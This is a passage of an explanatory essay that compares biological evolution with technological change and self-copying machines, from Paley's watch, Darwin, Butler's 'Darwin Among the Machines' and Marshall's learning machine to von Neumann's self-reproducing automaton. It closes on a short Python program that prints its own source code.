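# The comparison between biological evolution, self-replicating machines and technological change, from Darwin to AI

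## What is compared when technology is said to evolve

People who say that technology evolves mean that tools, machines and techniques develop in roughly the way species do. New designs are variations on older ones, a few catch on, and those become the models for later designs. This comparison often comes with a second idea, that a machine might build copies of itself, as living things do, and so evolve without human help. Taylor and Dorin (2020), in *Rise of the Self-Replicators*, date the first long discussions of machines that both reproduce and evolve to the decade after Charles Darwin published *On the Origin of Species* in 1859.

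The bicycle is a common example. Oberbroeckling's *Poster Reveals ‘Family Tree’ Of Bicycle Evolution and Design* describes a wall chart that arranges more than seventy bicycles by date, with coloured lines for each lineage. Around 1880 the standard machine was the Ordinary, later nicknamed the penny-farthing, on which the rider sat above a huge front wheel. Makers offered many alternatives, among them the Xtraordinary (1878), the Facile (1879) and the Club Safety (1885). In 1885 J. K. Starley introduced the Rover, which had most of the major features of a modern bicycle. Scientific American's *Bicycle Technology* (1973) repeats the common view that the Rover completed the development of the bicycle's form.

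In *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts*, the sociologists Pinch and Bijker (1984) describe the bicycle's early development as an alternation of variation and selection, and ask why some variants "die" whereas others "survive". They were criticizing histories that run in a straight line from the earliest machines to the modern one and treat every other design as an amusing aberration. Riders in the 1880s saw those other designs as serious rivals. Some of the forgotten designs sold commercially, while Lawson's Bicyclette, which in hindsight looks like a direct ancestor of the modern bicycle, failed on the market.

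The comparison seems natural because each bicycle resembles the ones before it, many lines come to an end, and the surviving designs suit their uses well although no single person planned the sequence. But a family tree of bicycles records only a pattern of descent, which more than one process can produce. Identifying the process requires a more exact idea of evolution than the tree provides.

### Variation, inheritance and selection

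In everyday English, anything that changes gradually "evolves", but biologists use the word for a change in the make-up of a population over generations. A cyclist who fits a sprung saddle has changed one bicycle, which is not evolution in the biologist's sense. The population of bicycles has evolved if sprung saddles go from a tenth of new bicycles to nine-tenths because makers copy them more often than plain ones.

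Three ingredients bring about this kind of change. Variation means that the members of a population differ from one another. Inheritance means that offspring, or copies, resemble what they came from more than they resemble the rest of the population. Selection means that some variants leave more offspring or copies than others because of the way they differ. The best-known statement comes from the geneticist Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, who reduced Darwin's theory to three conditions. In plain words:

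1. Individuals in a population differ in form, in the working of their bodies and in behaviour.
2. Different kinds of individual survive and reproduce at different rates, depending on the environment.
3. Parents and offspring are alike in how much they contribute to later generations.

While all three hold, the population will change.

In *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, the philosopher Godfrey-Smith (2007) points out that the last condition is flawed because it requires reproductive success to be heritable, when only the trait needs to be. If tall people in one generation have more children than short people, and height is heritable, the next generation will be taller on average, even if height no longer affects how many children people have.

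For example, a flask might hold 100 bacteria and a weak drug that 10 of them resist. The 10 resistant cells each divide in two, making 20. Half of the other 90 die and the rest divide in two, so there are still 90 of them.

| Generation | Resistant cells | Other cells | Resistant share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 90 | 10% |
| 1 | 20 | 90 | 18% |
| 2 | 40 | 90 | 31% |
| 3 | 80 | 90 | 47% |
| 4 | 160 | 90 | 64% |

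The rise disappears if any one condition is missing. If all the cells resist the drug from the start, there is no difference for selection to act on. If resistant cells leave no more daughters than the others, their share stays at 10%. And if the daughters of resistant cells are no more likely to resist the drug than other daughters, say one chance in ten, then about 11 of the 110 cells in the first generation resist it, which is still 10%.

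Whether a trait spreads depends on the environment as well as the trait. Lewontin reports test-tube experiments in which the biologist Sol Spiegelman and colleagues supplied strands of RNA, a chemical relative of DNA, with an enzyme that copies them. One mutant strand tolerated a chemical that slows the copying. With the chemical present, the mutant doubled every 2.0 minutes and the ordinary strand every 4.1. If mutants started as 1% of the strands and raw materials did not run out, they would make up about 26% after 20 minutes and 94% after 41. Without the chemical, both kinds doubled every 1.0 minutes, so mutants would have stayed at 1%.

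Godfrey-Smith adds cases that look like evolution by natural selection but are not, and cases that ought to show change but do not. All of them have counterparts in technology. A trait can spread by accident, or because it happens to accompany a useful one. If a maker paints its best-selling model black, black paint spreads too, though no buyer cares about the colour. He therefore insists that the variation must *cause* the difference in reproduction. Survival alone is a doubtful case. When ten designs come to market and eight fail, that is culling, and it becomes a full case of evolution only if the remaining two serve as models for a new round. It is also possible for all three conditions to be met and their effects to cancel out. In an example he adapts from the philosopher Robert Brandon, richer people have more children and wealth runs in families, but many children end up slightly poorer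 than their parents, so a population of twelve has exactly the same distribution of wealth in the next generation. The conditions are therefore a good guide with known exceptions, for which biologists have an exact accounting, the Price equation.

The recipe attracts students of technology because it requires so little. Lewontin notes that it specifies no mechanism of inheritance, and that a population would evolve just as well if offspring resembled their parents because of culture. It also doesn't require a struggle over scarce resources. When two strains of bacteria have more broth than they can eat, their proportions still change if one divides faster.

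An organism's genotype is the hereditary information it carries, nearly always as DNA. Its phenotype is what develops from that information in a particular environment, including its shape, chemistry and behaviour. A bicycle's design drawing is roughly like a genotype and the finished bicycle like a phenotype, but a rival firm can take the finished bicycle apart and copy it directly, including any improvement a mechanic has made since it left the factory.

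### Breeding, copying and self-copying

In natural selection, some heritable variants leave more copies than others without anyone choosing them. Artificial selection, or breeding, is the same process, except that people decide which variants leave copies, as when a farmer keeps seed only from the tallest wheat. Darwin used breeders' results to argue for what nature could do. Godfrey-Smith thinks biological theory doesn't need to distinguish natural from artificial selection, because preference and choice also drive many cases that everyone calls natural. He is surely right about the arithmetic, since the table above would look the same if a technician had picked out the resistant cells by hand. But the distinction matters for what happens next, because a breeder has a standard in view and can change it or give up.

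It is just as important to keep a thing that something else copies apart from a thing that copies itself. The biologist Richard Dawkins introduced the word replicator and defined it as "anything in the universe of which copies are made". The definition is deliberately wide. A page on a photocopier qualifies, although the photocopier does all the work. So does a gene, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Replication and Reproduction* (2001) uses the photocopier to make exactly this point: genes replicate only with the help of elaborate molecular machinery, which people tend to forget because they care about the text and not the copier. A strand of DNA on a glass slide just lies there. (Philosophers dispute whether natural selection needs replicators at all.)

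Self-replication is a stronger notion, in which a thing makes a copy of itself. Taylor and Dorin warn that, strictly speaking, nothing does this alone, because copying always requires a suitable structure in a suitable environment. Their working definition is a machine that can gather and process raw materials and manufacture a copy of itself within a stated range of environments. Self-replication is therefore a matter of degree, based on how much of the copying the thing does itself and how much depends on its surroundings.

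### Five questions to ask of anything that evolves

Lewontin's conditions help decide whether something evolves at all. They leave open most of what one would want to know about *how* it does. Five questions fill the gap:

1. What is the population, and what is its unit?
2. What carries the inheritance?
3. Where do variants come from?
4. Who or what decides which variants leave copies?
5. Does the thing carry its own copying machinery?

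A bacterium, a computer virus and a bicycle give these answers.

| | Bacterium | Computer virus | Bicycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population and unit | Cells in a flask or a body | Copies of a program on infected computers | Designs on the market |
| Inheritance | DNA | The program's code | Drawings, tools, skills, older machines |
| Source of variants | Copying errors and genes from other cells | Mostly programmers | Engineers and tinkerers |
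| Who or what decides | Nobody | Programmers up to release, nobody afterwards | Riders and makers |
| Own copying machinery | Yes | Instructions only | None |

The comparison between bicycles and organisms depends on the unit chosen. It fails for individual bicycles, which have no offspring, but Pinch and Bijker's variants are designs, which do have descendants. One could also count parts, such as the tyre, or whole firms, and the choice can change which variants selection favours. Lewontin describes a mould, *Aspergillus*, in which an abnormal particle outcompetes the normal one inside each cell, but a mould left with only abnormal particles dies. Selection therefore favours the abnormal kind among particles and the normal kind among whole moulds. Likewise, a tyre may spread through an industry while the firm that first sold it goes out of business.

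The inheritance condition is easier to meet. DNA and program code pass on structure almost perfectly. Workshop drawings and fitters' habits do so less accurately, but Lewontin's condition requires only that offspring resemble their parents more than they would by chance.

The three cases differ on the remaining questions, which the standard conditions don't help answer. Godfrey-Smith doesn't require variation to be random or evolution to involve replicators, and he doesn't distinguish natural from artificial selection. Bicycle designs can therefore evolve by his standard, despite the large differences between the three cases.

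The first thing to compare is the source of variants. Variation is blind when new variants arise regardless of whether they will be useful, and directed when something steers them towards usefulness. Bacterial mutations are blind, so drug resistance does not arise more often because a drug is coming. Variation in computer viruses is mostly directed, since random errors usually break a program and people write the working variants for a purpose. Taylor and Dorin mention recent viruses written to damage physical infrastructure. Bicycle makers also worked on specific problems, above all safety.

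Still, inventors can aim at a problem without foreseeing what will succeed. According to UMSL's *The Social Construction*, a set of university teaching notes on the bicycle case, John Dunlop thought the air-filled tyre was the best answer to vibration. Few people liked it; they found it ugly and impractical, and racing cyclists did not mind vibration. It won them over because it was faster. So the variation was directed at vibration but selected for speed. How far variation is directed also affects how much selection explains. If engineers always found the right design at the first attempt, they would deserve all the credit. Godfrey-Smith allows that selection can act on directed variants but grants that it may then explain less.

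Nobody decides which bacteria multiply. A computer virus is a mixed case. Its author chooses which version to release, but its spread then depends on which computers are open to it and which copies security software fails to recognise, much as the spread of bacteria depends on which ones survive a drug. The development of bicycles resembles breeding, since people choose every design that a factory repeats, but a pigeon breeder works to one standard, while several groups judged bicycles by different ones. For Pinch and Bijker, a problem exists only where some social group has it. The men who rode the Ordinary were "young men of means and nerve" who wanted sport, and its danger may have been part of the attraction. Women were expected to ride tricycles. In 1885 a magazine columnist assured a young lady that riding a bicycle was "not in itself sinful", and by 1890 a reviewer at the Stanley cycle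 exhibition was noting how many safety bicycles makers had adapted for women. Buyers chose individual bicycles, but nobody chose the modern bicycle as a whole. Its development was like breeding by many people who disagreed, and like natural selection it had no overall plan.

The things being compared differ most in how much of their own copying machinery they have. A bacterium carries nearly everything it needs to build another bacterium and takes only food and tolerable conditions from outside. The essay *Scaffolded Reproducers, Scaffolded Agents* uses "scaffolded" for things that can reproduce only with machinery that is not their own, such as genes and biological viruses. Computer viruses also fit this description, since the program holds the instructions and the infected computer carries them out. A bicycle holds no instructions and does no copying. Taylor and Dorin observe that other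 machines have probably made all its parts. Early bicycle makers did not need special machinery. The Franklin Institute's *Bicycle Technology* notes that sewing machine factories already had the equipment and skills to build bicycles, and some made the switch.

Because of this difference, a self-replicator can keep doubling for as long as materials last, whether or not anyone wants more of it, while bicycles multiply only as fast as factories make them, and production stops when people stop buying them. Whether something counts as a self-replicator depends on where one draws the boundary of the unit. A gene copies nothing without the cell around it, but a unit that includes the cell contains the copying machinery. One could likewise count a bicycle's factory, suppliers and workers as part of its unit. That larger unit makes bicycles and occasionally another factory, but people do much of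 the copying and nearly all of the deciding.

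## Darwin, Butler and machines that breed, 1802 to 1929

In 1802 the English clergyman William Paley imagined a machine that contained the equipment to make copies of itself, and used it to argue that God exists.

### Paley's watch

In *Natural Theology* (1802), Paley argued that a person who found a watch on a heath should conclude that somebody had made it for a purpose. A stone might have lain there for ever, but the watch's springs, wheels and pointer work together to tell the time, and would not do so if they had other shapes or were arranged in another order. He thought this conclusion would hold even if the finder had never seen anyone make a watch, the watch kept poor time, or some of its parts had no discoverable use. He argued that the eye gives the same proof of a maker as the telescope.

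Paley then supposed that the watch, as it ran, produced another watch like itself by means of a mould, or a set of lathes and files, inside the case. He thought this strengthened the argument for a watchmaker, even though the finder now knows of another way for the watch to have come about. He argued that the older watch makes the newer one only in the sense in which a stream grinds corn. The stream turns the mill but did not build it, and the older watch drives tools that it did not arrange. An endless line of earlier watches would not remove the need for a designer, he added, because a chain with infinitely many links can no more hold itself up than a chain with ten.

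Paley argued that a line of watches, each made by the one before, still needs a designer however far back it goes. He allowed one exception: if the difficulty grew smaller at each step back, one might exhaust it by going back far enough. He saw no such tendency in watches, and he was right, given his assumption that each watch produces one like itself, since the ancestors are then as intricate as their descendants. But if the copies differ a little and the better ones leave more copies, the ancestors can be simpler the further back one goes, and Paley's exception applies. Darwin had once found Paley's argument conclusive, but wrote late in life that it failed now that natural selection had been discovered. Natural selection explains only what happened after the first self-copying thing appeared. About the origin of that, Darwin wrote in *On the Origin of Species* (1859) only that life "was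 first breathed" into it.

### Pigeons, inventions and words

Darwin began the *Origin* with a process his readers could check, the breeding of pigeons. A fantail has thirty or forty tail feathers where other pigeons have twelve or fourteen, and a pouter can inflate an enormous crop. Darwin reckoned that an ornithologist who took the birds for wild ones would rank at least twenty kinds as separate species, yet he was convinced that all of them came from the wild rock-pigeon. Otherwise, he argued, breeders must have started from seven or eight wild species, several with freakish features, that had all since died out or escaped notice. To test this, he crossed white fantails with black barbs, then crossed their mottled offspring with each other. One grandchild was blue with a white rump and two black wing bars, like a wild rock-pigeon.

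People had made the breeds by picking out slight differences, generation after generation. Some breeders worked to a plan, such as Sir John Sebright, who used to say he could produce any given feather in three years but needed six for the head and beak. Darwin thought that what he called unconscious selection mattered more for his argument. People who want good pointers breed from their best dogs without any wish to change the breed, but over centuries it changes. Whoever first favoured a pigeon with a slightly larger tail did not foresee the fantail. Two owners kept flocks from the same stock of Leicester sheep for more than fifty years without bringing in outside blood, and the flocks came to look like different varieties, though neither man had intended this.

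Animals have more young than can survive, and slight advantages decide which ones do, so the struggle for existence selects among variants much as a breeder would. Darwin chose the term natural selection "to mark its relation to man's power of selection". But he wrote that people can act only on traits they see and select for their own good, while nature acts on every internal organ and only for the good of the organism.

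Unconscious selection is the part of this argument that fits technology best, since the buyers of bicycles had no more of a plan than the pointer owners. Darwin did not draw that parallel, and he mentioned machines only to explain organisms. In the closing chapter he asked naturalists to stop looking at a living thing as someone ignorant of ships looks at a ship, and to see each complex organ as the sum of many contrivances, much as people see a great invention as the sum of "the labour, the experience, the reason, and even the blunders of numerous workmen". The comparison helps a reader believe that something intricate can come from many small steps, but the steps are not alike. An improvement to a machine is useful to the machine's owner, whereas each contrivance in an organism, Darwin wrote, is useful to its possessor.

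Darwin had used inventions to illustrate natural selection, but he regarded words as an actual case of it. In *The Descent of Man* (1871) he listed parallels between languages and species. Both fall into groups within groups, neither reappears once extinct, and both keep useless remnants of older forms, such as the *m* of *am*, which once meant "I". The philologist Max Müller had written of a struggle for life among words, in which the shorter and easier forms win, and Darwin commented that the survival of favoured words "is natural selection". Speakers learn words from other speakers, some words spread at the expense of others, and nobody controls the language as a whole.

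### Gray's boats

The American botanist Asa Gray, a friend and ally of Darwin's, was quicker to apply the comparison to technology. He did so in *Darwin on the origin of species* (1860), a long review for the *Atlantic Monthly*. Taylor and Dorin quote the review in their chapter *Babbage Meets Darwin* and think it may contain the first published analogy between biological evolution and the evolution of technology.

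Gray compared variation to a boatman fitting a new rig or rudder to an old boat. Old boats wear out or sink, and people choose the best sorts for each use and improve them further. The original boat gives rise to the scow, the skiff and the sloop, while the kinds in between go out of use. Gray called this natural selection, although it is breeding, because people do the choosing. He added that boats would pass on their variations as cattle do "if boats could engender".

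Boats cannot replicate themselves, so Gray had seen where the comparison was weakest. But his condition is stricter than necessary, because a builder who likes the new rudder can copy it. Boats, like bicycles, therefore have inheritance without self-replication.

Gray and Darwin disagreed about the source of variants, and their argument again drew on things that people build. Gray advised Darwin to suppose that variation follows useful lines, as if something had guided it, and he reprinted his articles under the title *Natural Selection Not Inconsistent with Natural Theology*. Darwin replied in *The Variation of Animals and Plants under Domestication* (1868) with the example of an architect who builds a house from rough stones at the foot of a cliff, choosing wedge-shaped ones for the arches and long ones for the lintels. The shape of each stone depends on the nature of the rock and the way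 the cliff broke, neither of which has any connection with the house. In this example variation is undirected, and selection alone fits the parts to their use. Boatbuilding is closer to Gray's picture, because builders design new rudders deliberately.

### Butler's rival species

Samuel Butler left England in 1859, the year Darwin published the *Origin*, to farm sheep in New Zealand. His biographer Jones (1912) dated Butler's reading of the book to 1860 or 1861 and noted that he wrote a dialogue about it. On 13 June 1863 the Christchurch newspaper *The Press* printed Butler's letter *Darwin Among the Machines*, signed "Cellarius".

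Butler treated machines as a new kingdom of life that had arisen after plants and animals. Darwin had written that analogy would lead him "one step further", to a single ancestor for every living thing. Butler borrowed the phrase and traced all machinery back to the lever. His other parallels follow the *Origin* as closely. He wrote that watches descend from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century, and that clocks would become extinct, as some reptiles had, if watches ever replaced them. He also argued that machines have organs that no longer do anything, such as the small knob under the bowl of a tobacco pipe, which is the remnant of a flat foot on which older pipes rested.

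Butler wrote that usefulness to people takes the place of natural selection in machines, which makes people the breeders. He predicted that machines would overtake people, who keep giving them more strength and more "self-regulating, self-acting power", and that people would in time be to machines what horses and dogs are to people. He expected machines to treat people kindly because they would still need people to feed them, repair them and deliver their young. He joked that nothing would please the human race more than "a fertile union between two steam engines", but that day seemed remote. He ended by calling for the destruction of every machine, and added that if this was already impossible, human servitude had begun.

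Butler's argument requires only that each improvement suits the person who makes it or pays for it. The machines need not want anything or copy themselves. Darwin's sheep owners ended up with two varieties that neither had intended, and in Butler's account machine users acquire a master in the same way. Butler showed that people were coming to depend on machines and concluded that machines would rule them, but a farmer who cannot live without wheat still decides which wheat to sow. Butler's conclusion would follow only if people lost control over which machines are copied, and his letter gives no argument that they will.

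### The machine as a limb

Two years later, on 29 July 1865, *The Press* published Butler's *Lucubratio Ebria* (roughly, "drunken night thoughts"), now among his *Canterbury Pieces*. In it he rejected the view of "a previous correspondent of this paper", who was Butler himself, that machines are living things on their way to victory over people.

Butler now argued that machines are limbs. Animals, he said, never shaped their own bodies on purpose, but at some point an ape-like ancestor learned to carry a stick, and from then on people could deliberately add parts to themselves. In his account, an umbrella is an organ for keeping dry, a pocket-book holds part of its owner's memory, and a railway train is a foot "which five hundred may own at once". He concluded that the rich are more highly organised than the poor, since they command more limbs, and declared in mock seriousness that the Rothschilds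 were the most astonishing organisms the world had seen. He also ranked peoples by their tools, with the contempt for Australians and Chinese that was common among colonists.

Butler published an enlarged version of the first letter in a London paper in the same month as the whisky essay, so he had not simply changed his mind between 1863 and 1865. The two pictures are different theories, with different answers to most questions about anything that evolves.

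| | Rival species (1863) | Extended body (1865) |
|---|---|---|
| Population and unit | Machines, in species and varieties | People together with their tools |
| Inheritance | The build of earlier machines | Parents, institutions and the state of engineering |
| Source of variants | Human ingenuity | Human forethought, plus chance changes in the body |
| Who or what decides | People, by what is useful to them | Natural selection among people and societies |
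| Own copying machinery | None yet | People have children and teach their skills |

The two views also make different predictions about harmful machines. If a machine is a limb, a harmful one handicaps the people who have it and should tend to disappear along with them. If machines are a separate population, a harmful one can spread as long as people keep copying it, like the abnormal particles in Lewontin's mould. Both can happen at once, to different machines or even to the same one.

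The limb theory has trouble explaining how fast tools spread. Watches can spread through a town in a few years, far too fast for watch owners to have outbred everyone else. Butler partly met this difficulty when he wrote that people are children of "the plough, the spade, and the ship" as well as of their parents. But people receive that sort of inheritance through teaching and purchase, so a tool's success no longer depends on how many descendants its owner has. In a later preface to *Erewhon*, Butler recalled that this second view of machines had led him to the theory of *Life and Habit* (1877), which explains heredity as a kind of unconscious memory.

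Taylor and Dorin restate the essay in terms of modern biology. Tools would belong to the extended phenotype, Dawkins's term for effects that genes have outside the body, such as a beaver's dam. They would also be a form of niche construction, in which organisms change their surroundings, and the changes then affect the organisms' own evolution. Some recent writers go further and treat humans and AI as one evolutionary individual.

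Karl Marx, who had read Darwin with enthusiasm, also thought of tools as organs. In a footnote to *Capital* (1867) he credited Darwin with drawing attention to the history of "Nature's Technology", the organs that plants and animals use to stay alive. He suggested that the productive organs of human society deserved the same attention. He thought such a history would show how little any eighteenth-century invention owed to a single person, and that it should be easier to write than Darwin's because people have made human history but not natural history. Marx was proposing a research programme and offered no theory of selection. The collector Augustus Pitt-Rivers was soon arranging weapons and tools in series that looked like lines of descent.

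### Clover, bees and steam engines

Butler put both theories into *Erewhon* (1872), a novel about a country without modern machinery. Its people once fought a civil war over a treatise that the narrator calls the "Book of the Machines", and afterwards destroyed every invention less than 271 years old. The author of the treatise takes the view of the 1863 letter. Another Erewhonian writer answers him with the theory of limbs but loses the argument.

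The treatise answers an objection that the letter had only joked about, that machines do not reproduce, since people make them. Its author replies that nearly every machine is made with the help of other machines, and that a living thing may also need outside help to breed. Red clover sets no seed unless bumblebees carry its pollen, as Butler could have read in the *Origin*, yet nobody concludes that clover has no reproductive system. The author counts the bees as part of that system and suggests that people may be part of the machines' reproductive system in the same way.

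Another objection is that machines do not make their own kind. No steam engine, for example, ever built another steam engine. Butler replied that a complicated machine is "a city or society". Specialised machines make each of its parts, and another department puts the parts together. Engineering as a whole can therefore breed, although no single engine does. The later idea of closure, that a set of machines can together make every part of the set, is a precise version of Butler's argument.

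Butler's change of unit is a good answer and describes how industry worked, but his clover example proves less than he wanted. A bee carries pollen between flowers, but the plan of the plant is inside the pollen and the seed, and the bee adds nothing to it. Engineers carry the plan of the steam engine in their drawings and skills. Butler had good grounds for saying that a thing can reproduce with help, but he had not found anything in the machines that corresponds to the seed.

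*Erewhon* also explains more explicitly than the letter why people go on improving machines that may harm them. As Taylor and Dorin read it, the market drives the process. People work endlessly to make machines "breed better and better" because it pays them to, and the machines live off the human preference for material gain. Butler also warned that if machines made the strong and the weak equally capable, selection would stop favouring strong bodies, and the human body might shrink to a rudimentary organ.

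Readers soon disagreed about whether Butler was mocking Darwin. Some reviewers supposed that he had used Darwin's reasoning to prove steam engines alive in order to show that the reasoning was flawed. In the preface to the second edition of *Erewhon*, Butler denied any such intention, professed the deepest admiration for Darwin, and hinted that his real target was a different book that misused analogy. Later commentators have remained divided. The novelist E. M. Forster, who admired Butler, observed that he mixed the actual with the impossible until the reader could not tell them apart. Butler's denial deserves weight because he made it within months of publication, years before his bitter public quarrel with Darwin, but it does not show whether he believed the argument about machines. He had published that argument under a pseudonym and rebutted it two years later, so he had probably not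 settled the matter for himself.

### Marshall's machine and its descendants

Around 1867 Alfred Marshall, later one of the founders of modern economics, read a paper titled "Ye Machine" to a small discussion society. He was then a young Cambridge fellow with an interest in the mind, and he wanted to know how much of thought a mechanism could reproduce. He described a device with sensors, moving parts and many wheels inside. When two wheels happen to turn at the same time, the machine joins them with a loose band. The band tightens each time they turn together again, until turning one wheel reliably turns the other. The machine thus learns which things go together, and Marshall explained how it could also learn from the good and bad results of its actions.

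Marshall then supposed that the machine, "like Paley's watch, might make others like itself". Accidents would make the descendants differ slightly from the parent. Those that suited their surroundings would find fuel most easily and run longest, and natural selection would be "in full operation". Paley had treated self-copying as the supreme proof of design, but Marshall's addition of accidental variation meant that self-copying machines could improve without a designer.

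Marshall's machines resemble bacteria far more closely than Gray's boats or Butler's engines do. Their variation is blind, nobody chooses among them, and they do their own copying. Marshall wrote that the best machines would stay active longest, but he did not say that they would make more copies. He also did not say outright that a new machine would start with its parent's tightened bands, though his phrase "hereditary and accumulated instinct" suggests it. If so, the machines would be closer to bicycles than to bacteria in one respect, because they would pass on what they had learned as well as how they were built.

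Marshall expected selection among machines to favour cooperation, communication and even sympathy. He also thought that a powerful enough machine might discover laws unknown to people and dig for its own coal. Few people heard any of this, since the paper stayed unpublished until 1994. In his *Principles of Economics* (1890) he compared industries with organisms and called economic biology the economist's "Mecca", but the self-copying machine was gone. (In 1877 he had married Mary Paley, William Paley's great-granddaughter.)

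George Eliot reached a wider public with a chapter of her last book, *Impressions of Theophrastus Such* (1879). Her narrator foresees machines that can supply, repair and reproduce themselves. They take the jobs of unskilled workers first, then those of the most intellectual, and finally replace the human race. Butler thought Eliot had "cribbed" *Erewhon*. Taylor and Dorin think it quite possible that she had the idea independently, since she read the *Origin* within days of its publication and knew Darwin personally, but they allow that she may have been deliberately alluding to Butler.

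Eliot added a question about consciousness. The machines in Butler's 1863 letter enjoy a perpetual calm, but hers feel nothing. Her narrator wonders whether awareness is an "idle parasite" on the body's work, and imagines a planet of unconscious beings whose activities are as delicate as human speech, with "no consciousness there even to enjoy the silence". If unconscious machines can do everything as well as conscious beings, selection would not favor awareness. This inference assumes that consciousness does no useful work. The other speaker in the chapter does not share this assumption, and Eliot did not try to prove it.

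### Bernal's globes and the missing design

By the 1920s self-reproducing machines were familiar in fiction. The British crystallographer J. D. Bernal brought them into scientific speculation with *The World, the Flesh and the Devil* (1929), which Taylor and Dorin describe in *Robot Evolution and the Fate of Humanity*, another chapter of their book. Bernal proposed hollow globes in space, about ten miles across, each housing twenty or thirty thousand people. A globe would capture sunlight, collect meteoric matter, recycle its waste and repair its own skin. It would also reproduce, most probably by building a second globe alongside itself until the new one could live independently. Alternatively, it might build a new globe inside itself, as a crustacean grows a new shell, or add sections in a spiral like a mollusc.

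Bernal then applied Darwin's reasoning to the globes. They would come to differ because of their construction and their colonists' leanings. They would compete for sunlight and matter, and the pressure would eventually drive some colony out of the solar system. Both of Butler's theories apply to this scheme, since the globe is a machine that breeds and also a shared body for the people inside. Those people choose how to build the next globe, so variation is largely directed, even though nobody controls the population of globes. Bernal was more cautious about artificial life, which he expected people to use as a servant and let evolve freely only in experiments.

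None of these writers explained how a machine could hold its own design and pass it on. Darwin could not explain heredity in animals either, and admitted that the laws of variation were mostly unknown. This did little harm to his argument, because anyone can see that calves resemble cows. Nobody had seen a machine produce offspring that resembled it, so an argument about evolving machines had to explain how this could happen. Bernal avoided the difficulty by keeping engineers aboard. Marshall avoided it by referring to Paley, who had only suggested a mould or some tools.

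A mould for making watch parts would not be enough for the self-reproducing watch that William Paley imagined in 1802. For the second watch to make a third, it would need a mould too, so the first would also need a mould for making moulds, then something to make that, and so on without end. Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), the source of the word *robot*, comes nearer to a solution. Its robots run the factory that makes robots, but they cannot make more without a secret formula, written in a document kept in a safe. Taylor and Dorin compare this document to the robots' DNA. Čapek separated the instructions from the machinery that carries them out, but he did not ask how a robot might come to contain its own instructions.

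In 1891 the American writer Wilford Hall accepted that a machine might reproduce, but held that no inventor expects a machine to produce inventions "even still more complex than itself". This was reasonable, since a lathe is usually more complicated than the things people make on it, and no one refuted it until the late 1940s. If Hall was right, a line of self-copying machines could at best stay as complex as it was, and Marshall's natural selection would have no improvements to select.

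## Von Neumann's account of how a machine can copy itself, 1948 to 1966

In September 1948 the mathematician John von Neumann gave a lecture in Pasadena on automata, machines that run by themselves according to fixed rules. He had helped design some of the first electronic computers and wanted principles for building far more complicated ones. Near the end he took up a difficulty Wilford Hall had raised in 1891, that machines do not produce anything more complex than themselves, and outlined a machine that could. The lecture came out in 1951 as *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*. He returned to the subject in five lectures at the University of Illinois in 1949, and then in a long manuscript he never finished. Arthur Burks, a logician who had worked with him, edited the lectures and completed the manuscript for *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966), published nine years after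 von Neumann's death.

### Why machines seemed bound to make simpler machines

Von Neumann saw a general reason why machine tools are more complicated than their products. A machine that builds another must somehow contain a complete description of it, along with equipment that interprets the description and carries it out. This makes the builder more complicated than the product, so each generation of machine-building machines should be simpler than the last.

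Organisms don't follow this rule. Rabbits produce rabbits as complex as themselves, and over long periods the descendants of simple organisms became much more complex. Von Neumann told his Illinois audience that either conclusion can seem obvious, depending on whether one thinks about machine tools or animals.

By this reasoning a machine cannot even make its equal, because the description it must contain is part of the machine. The description would have to include a description of itself, which would have to include another, and so on without end. A painting of everything in a room has the same problem if it hangs in that room, because it must include a small picture of itself, with a smaller one inside that. Paley's watch, with its moulds for making moulds, leads to a similar regress.

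One way out is to do without a stored description. Von Neumann imagined a machine tool that goes over any object, lists the parts and their connections, and builds a duplicate. This comes close to self-replication, because the tool can be given another like itself to copy. He preferred a machine that starts from a description, because a machine's parts connect in all directions, which makes it hard to track which ones the tool has already recorded. McMullin, Taylor and von Kamp, in *Who Needs Genomes?*, give two deeper reasons, both von Neumann's. A running machine changes during the inspection, so the duplicate may not match it. And a tool cannot see inside a solid object without taking it apart, although it can read a chain from one end to the other.

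### A reservoir of parts

To make the problem exact, von Neumann imagined a reservoir in which large numbers of ready-made parts float about. He asked whether one could build a machine from these parts that would assemble others exactly like itself.

An explanation of how a machine can build a copy of itself from parts depends on what counts as a part. If whole organisms count, nothing remains to explain, and if the parts are atoms, the question of copying gets lost in the details of physics and chemistry. Von Neumann settled on about a dozen simple parts and admitted that only common sense could justify the choice.

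Burks reconstructed eight of the parts from the notes and memories of people who heard von Neumann speak in Princeton in June 1948. Four of them handle signals: a source of pulses, a part that responds to either of two pulses, a part that responds only to both together, and a part that one pulse can block. The others are a rigid girder, a muscle that contracts to zero length when a pulse reaches it, a welder and a cutter. To join two girders, the machine uses one muscle to pull their ends together and another to pull the welder up to them. The welder fuses the ends and the muscles relax. The machine identifies parts by touching them with two feelers and checking, for example, whether they carry a signal, which a girder does not, or contract, as a muscle does.

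Girders can also store a description. Von Neumann proposed a long chain of them, with a short girder sticking out sideways at some joints. A side girder stands for 1 and a bare joint for 0.

### Constructor, copier and controller

Von Neumann took his main idea from the logician Alan Turing, who had shown in the 1930s that a single computing machine can do the work of any other if it receives a description of the other machine. Turing's machines only write marks on a tape. Von Neumann wanted the equivalent for machines that produce other machines. In the lettering of the 1948 lecture, his design works as follows:

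- A, the universal constructor, builds any machine whose description it receives, using parts from the reservoir.
- B, the copier, duplicates any description it receives. It does not interpret what it copies. Von Neumann compared it to a device that reads one punched tape and punches another just like it.
- C, the controller, makes A build the machine that a description specifies, makes B copy the description, puts the copy into the new machine and cuts the new machine loose.
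- D is A, B and C joined together.

D does nothing until it has a description to work from. The last step is to write a description of D and put it into D. Von Neumann called the result E.

| Step | What the reservoir then contains |
|---|---|
| Start | D with its description |
| A follows the description | D with its description, and a new D without one |
| B copies the description | The same, and a loose copy of the description |
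| C inserts the copy and lets go | Two machines, each a D with its description |

E has now made another E. There is no infinite regress, because the description covers only D and doesn't need to describe itself. The offspring gets its description from the copier. The machine uses the same text twice, once as instructions to follow and once as an object to copy without reading it. Von Neumann added that the order of events is also sound, since D is complete before anyone writes its description, and inserting the description doesn't change D.

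This machine needs one constructor that can follow any description and one copier that can duplicate any description, whereas Paley's watch would need an endless series of moulds. Butler's steam engines lacked such a description, a counterpart to the clover's seed. Von Neumann also noted that A, B and C can replicate themselves only in combination.

### A program that prints itself

A two-line computer program can use a text in both of these ways. The program below, written in Python, prints its own two lines and nothing else. Programmers call such a program a quine.

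```
t = 'print("t =", repr(t)); print(t)'
print("t =", repr(t)); print(t)
```

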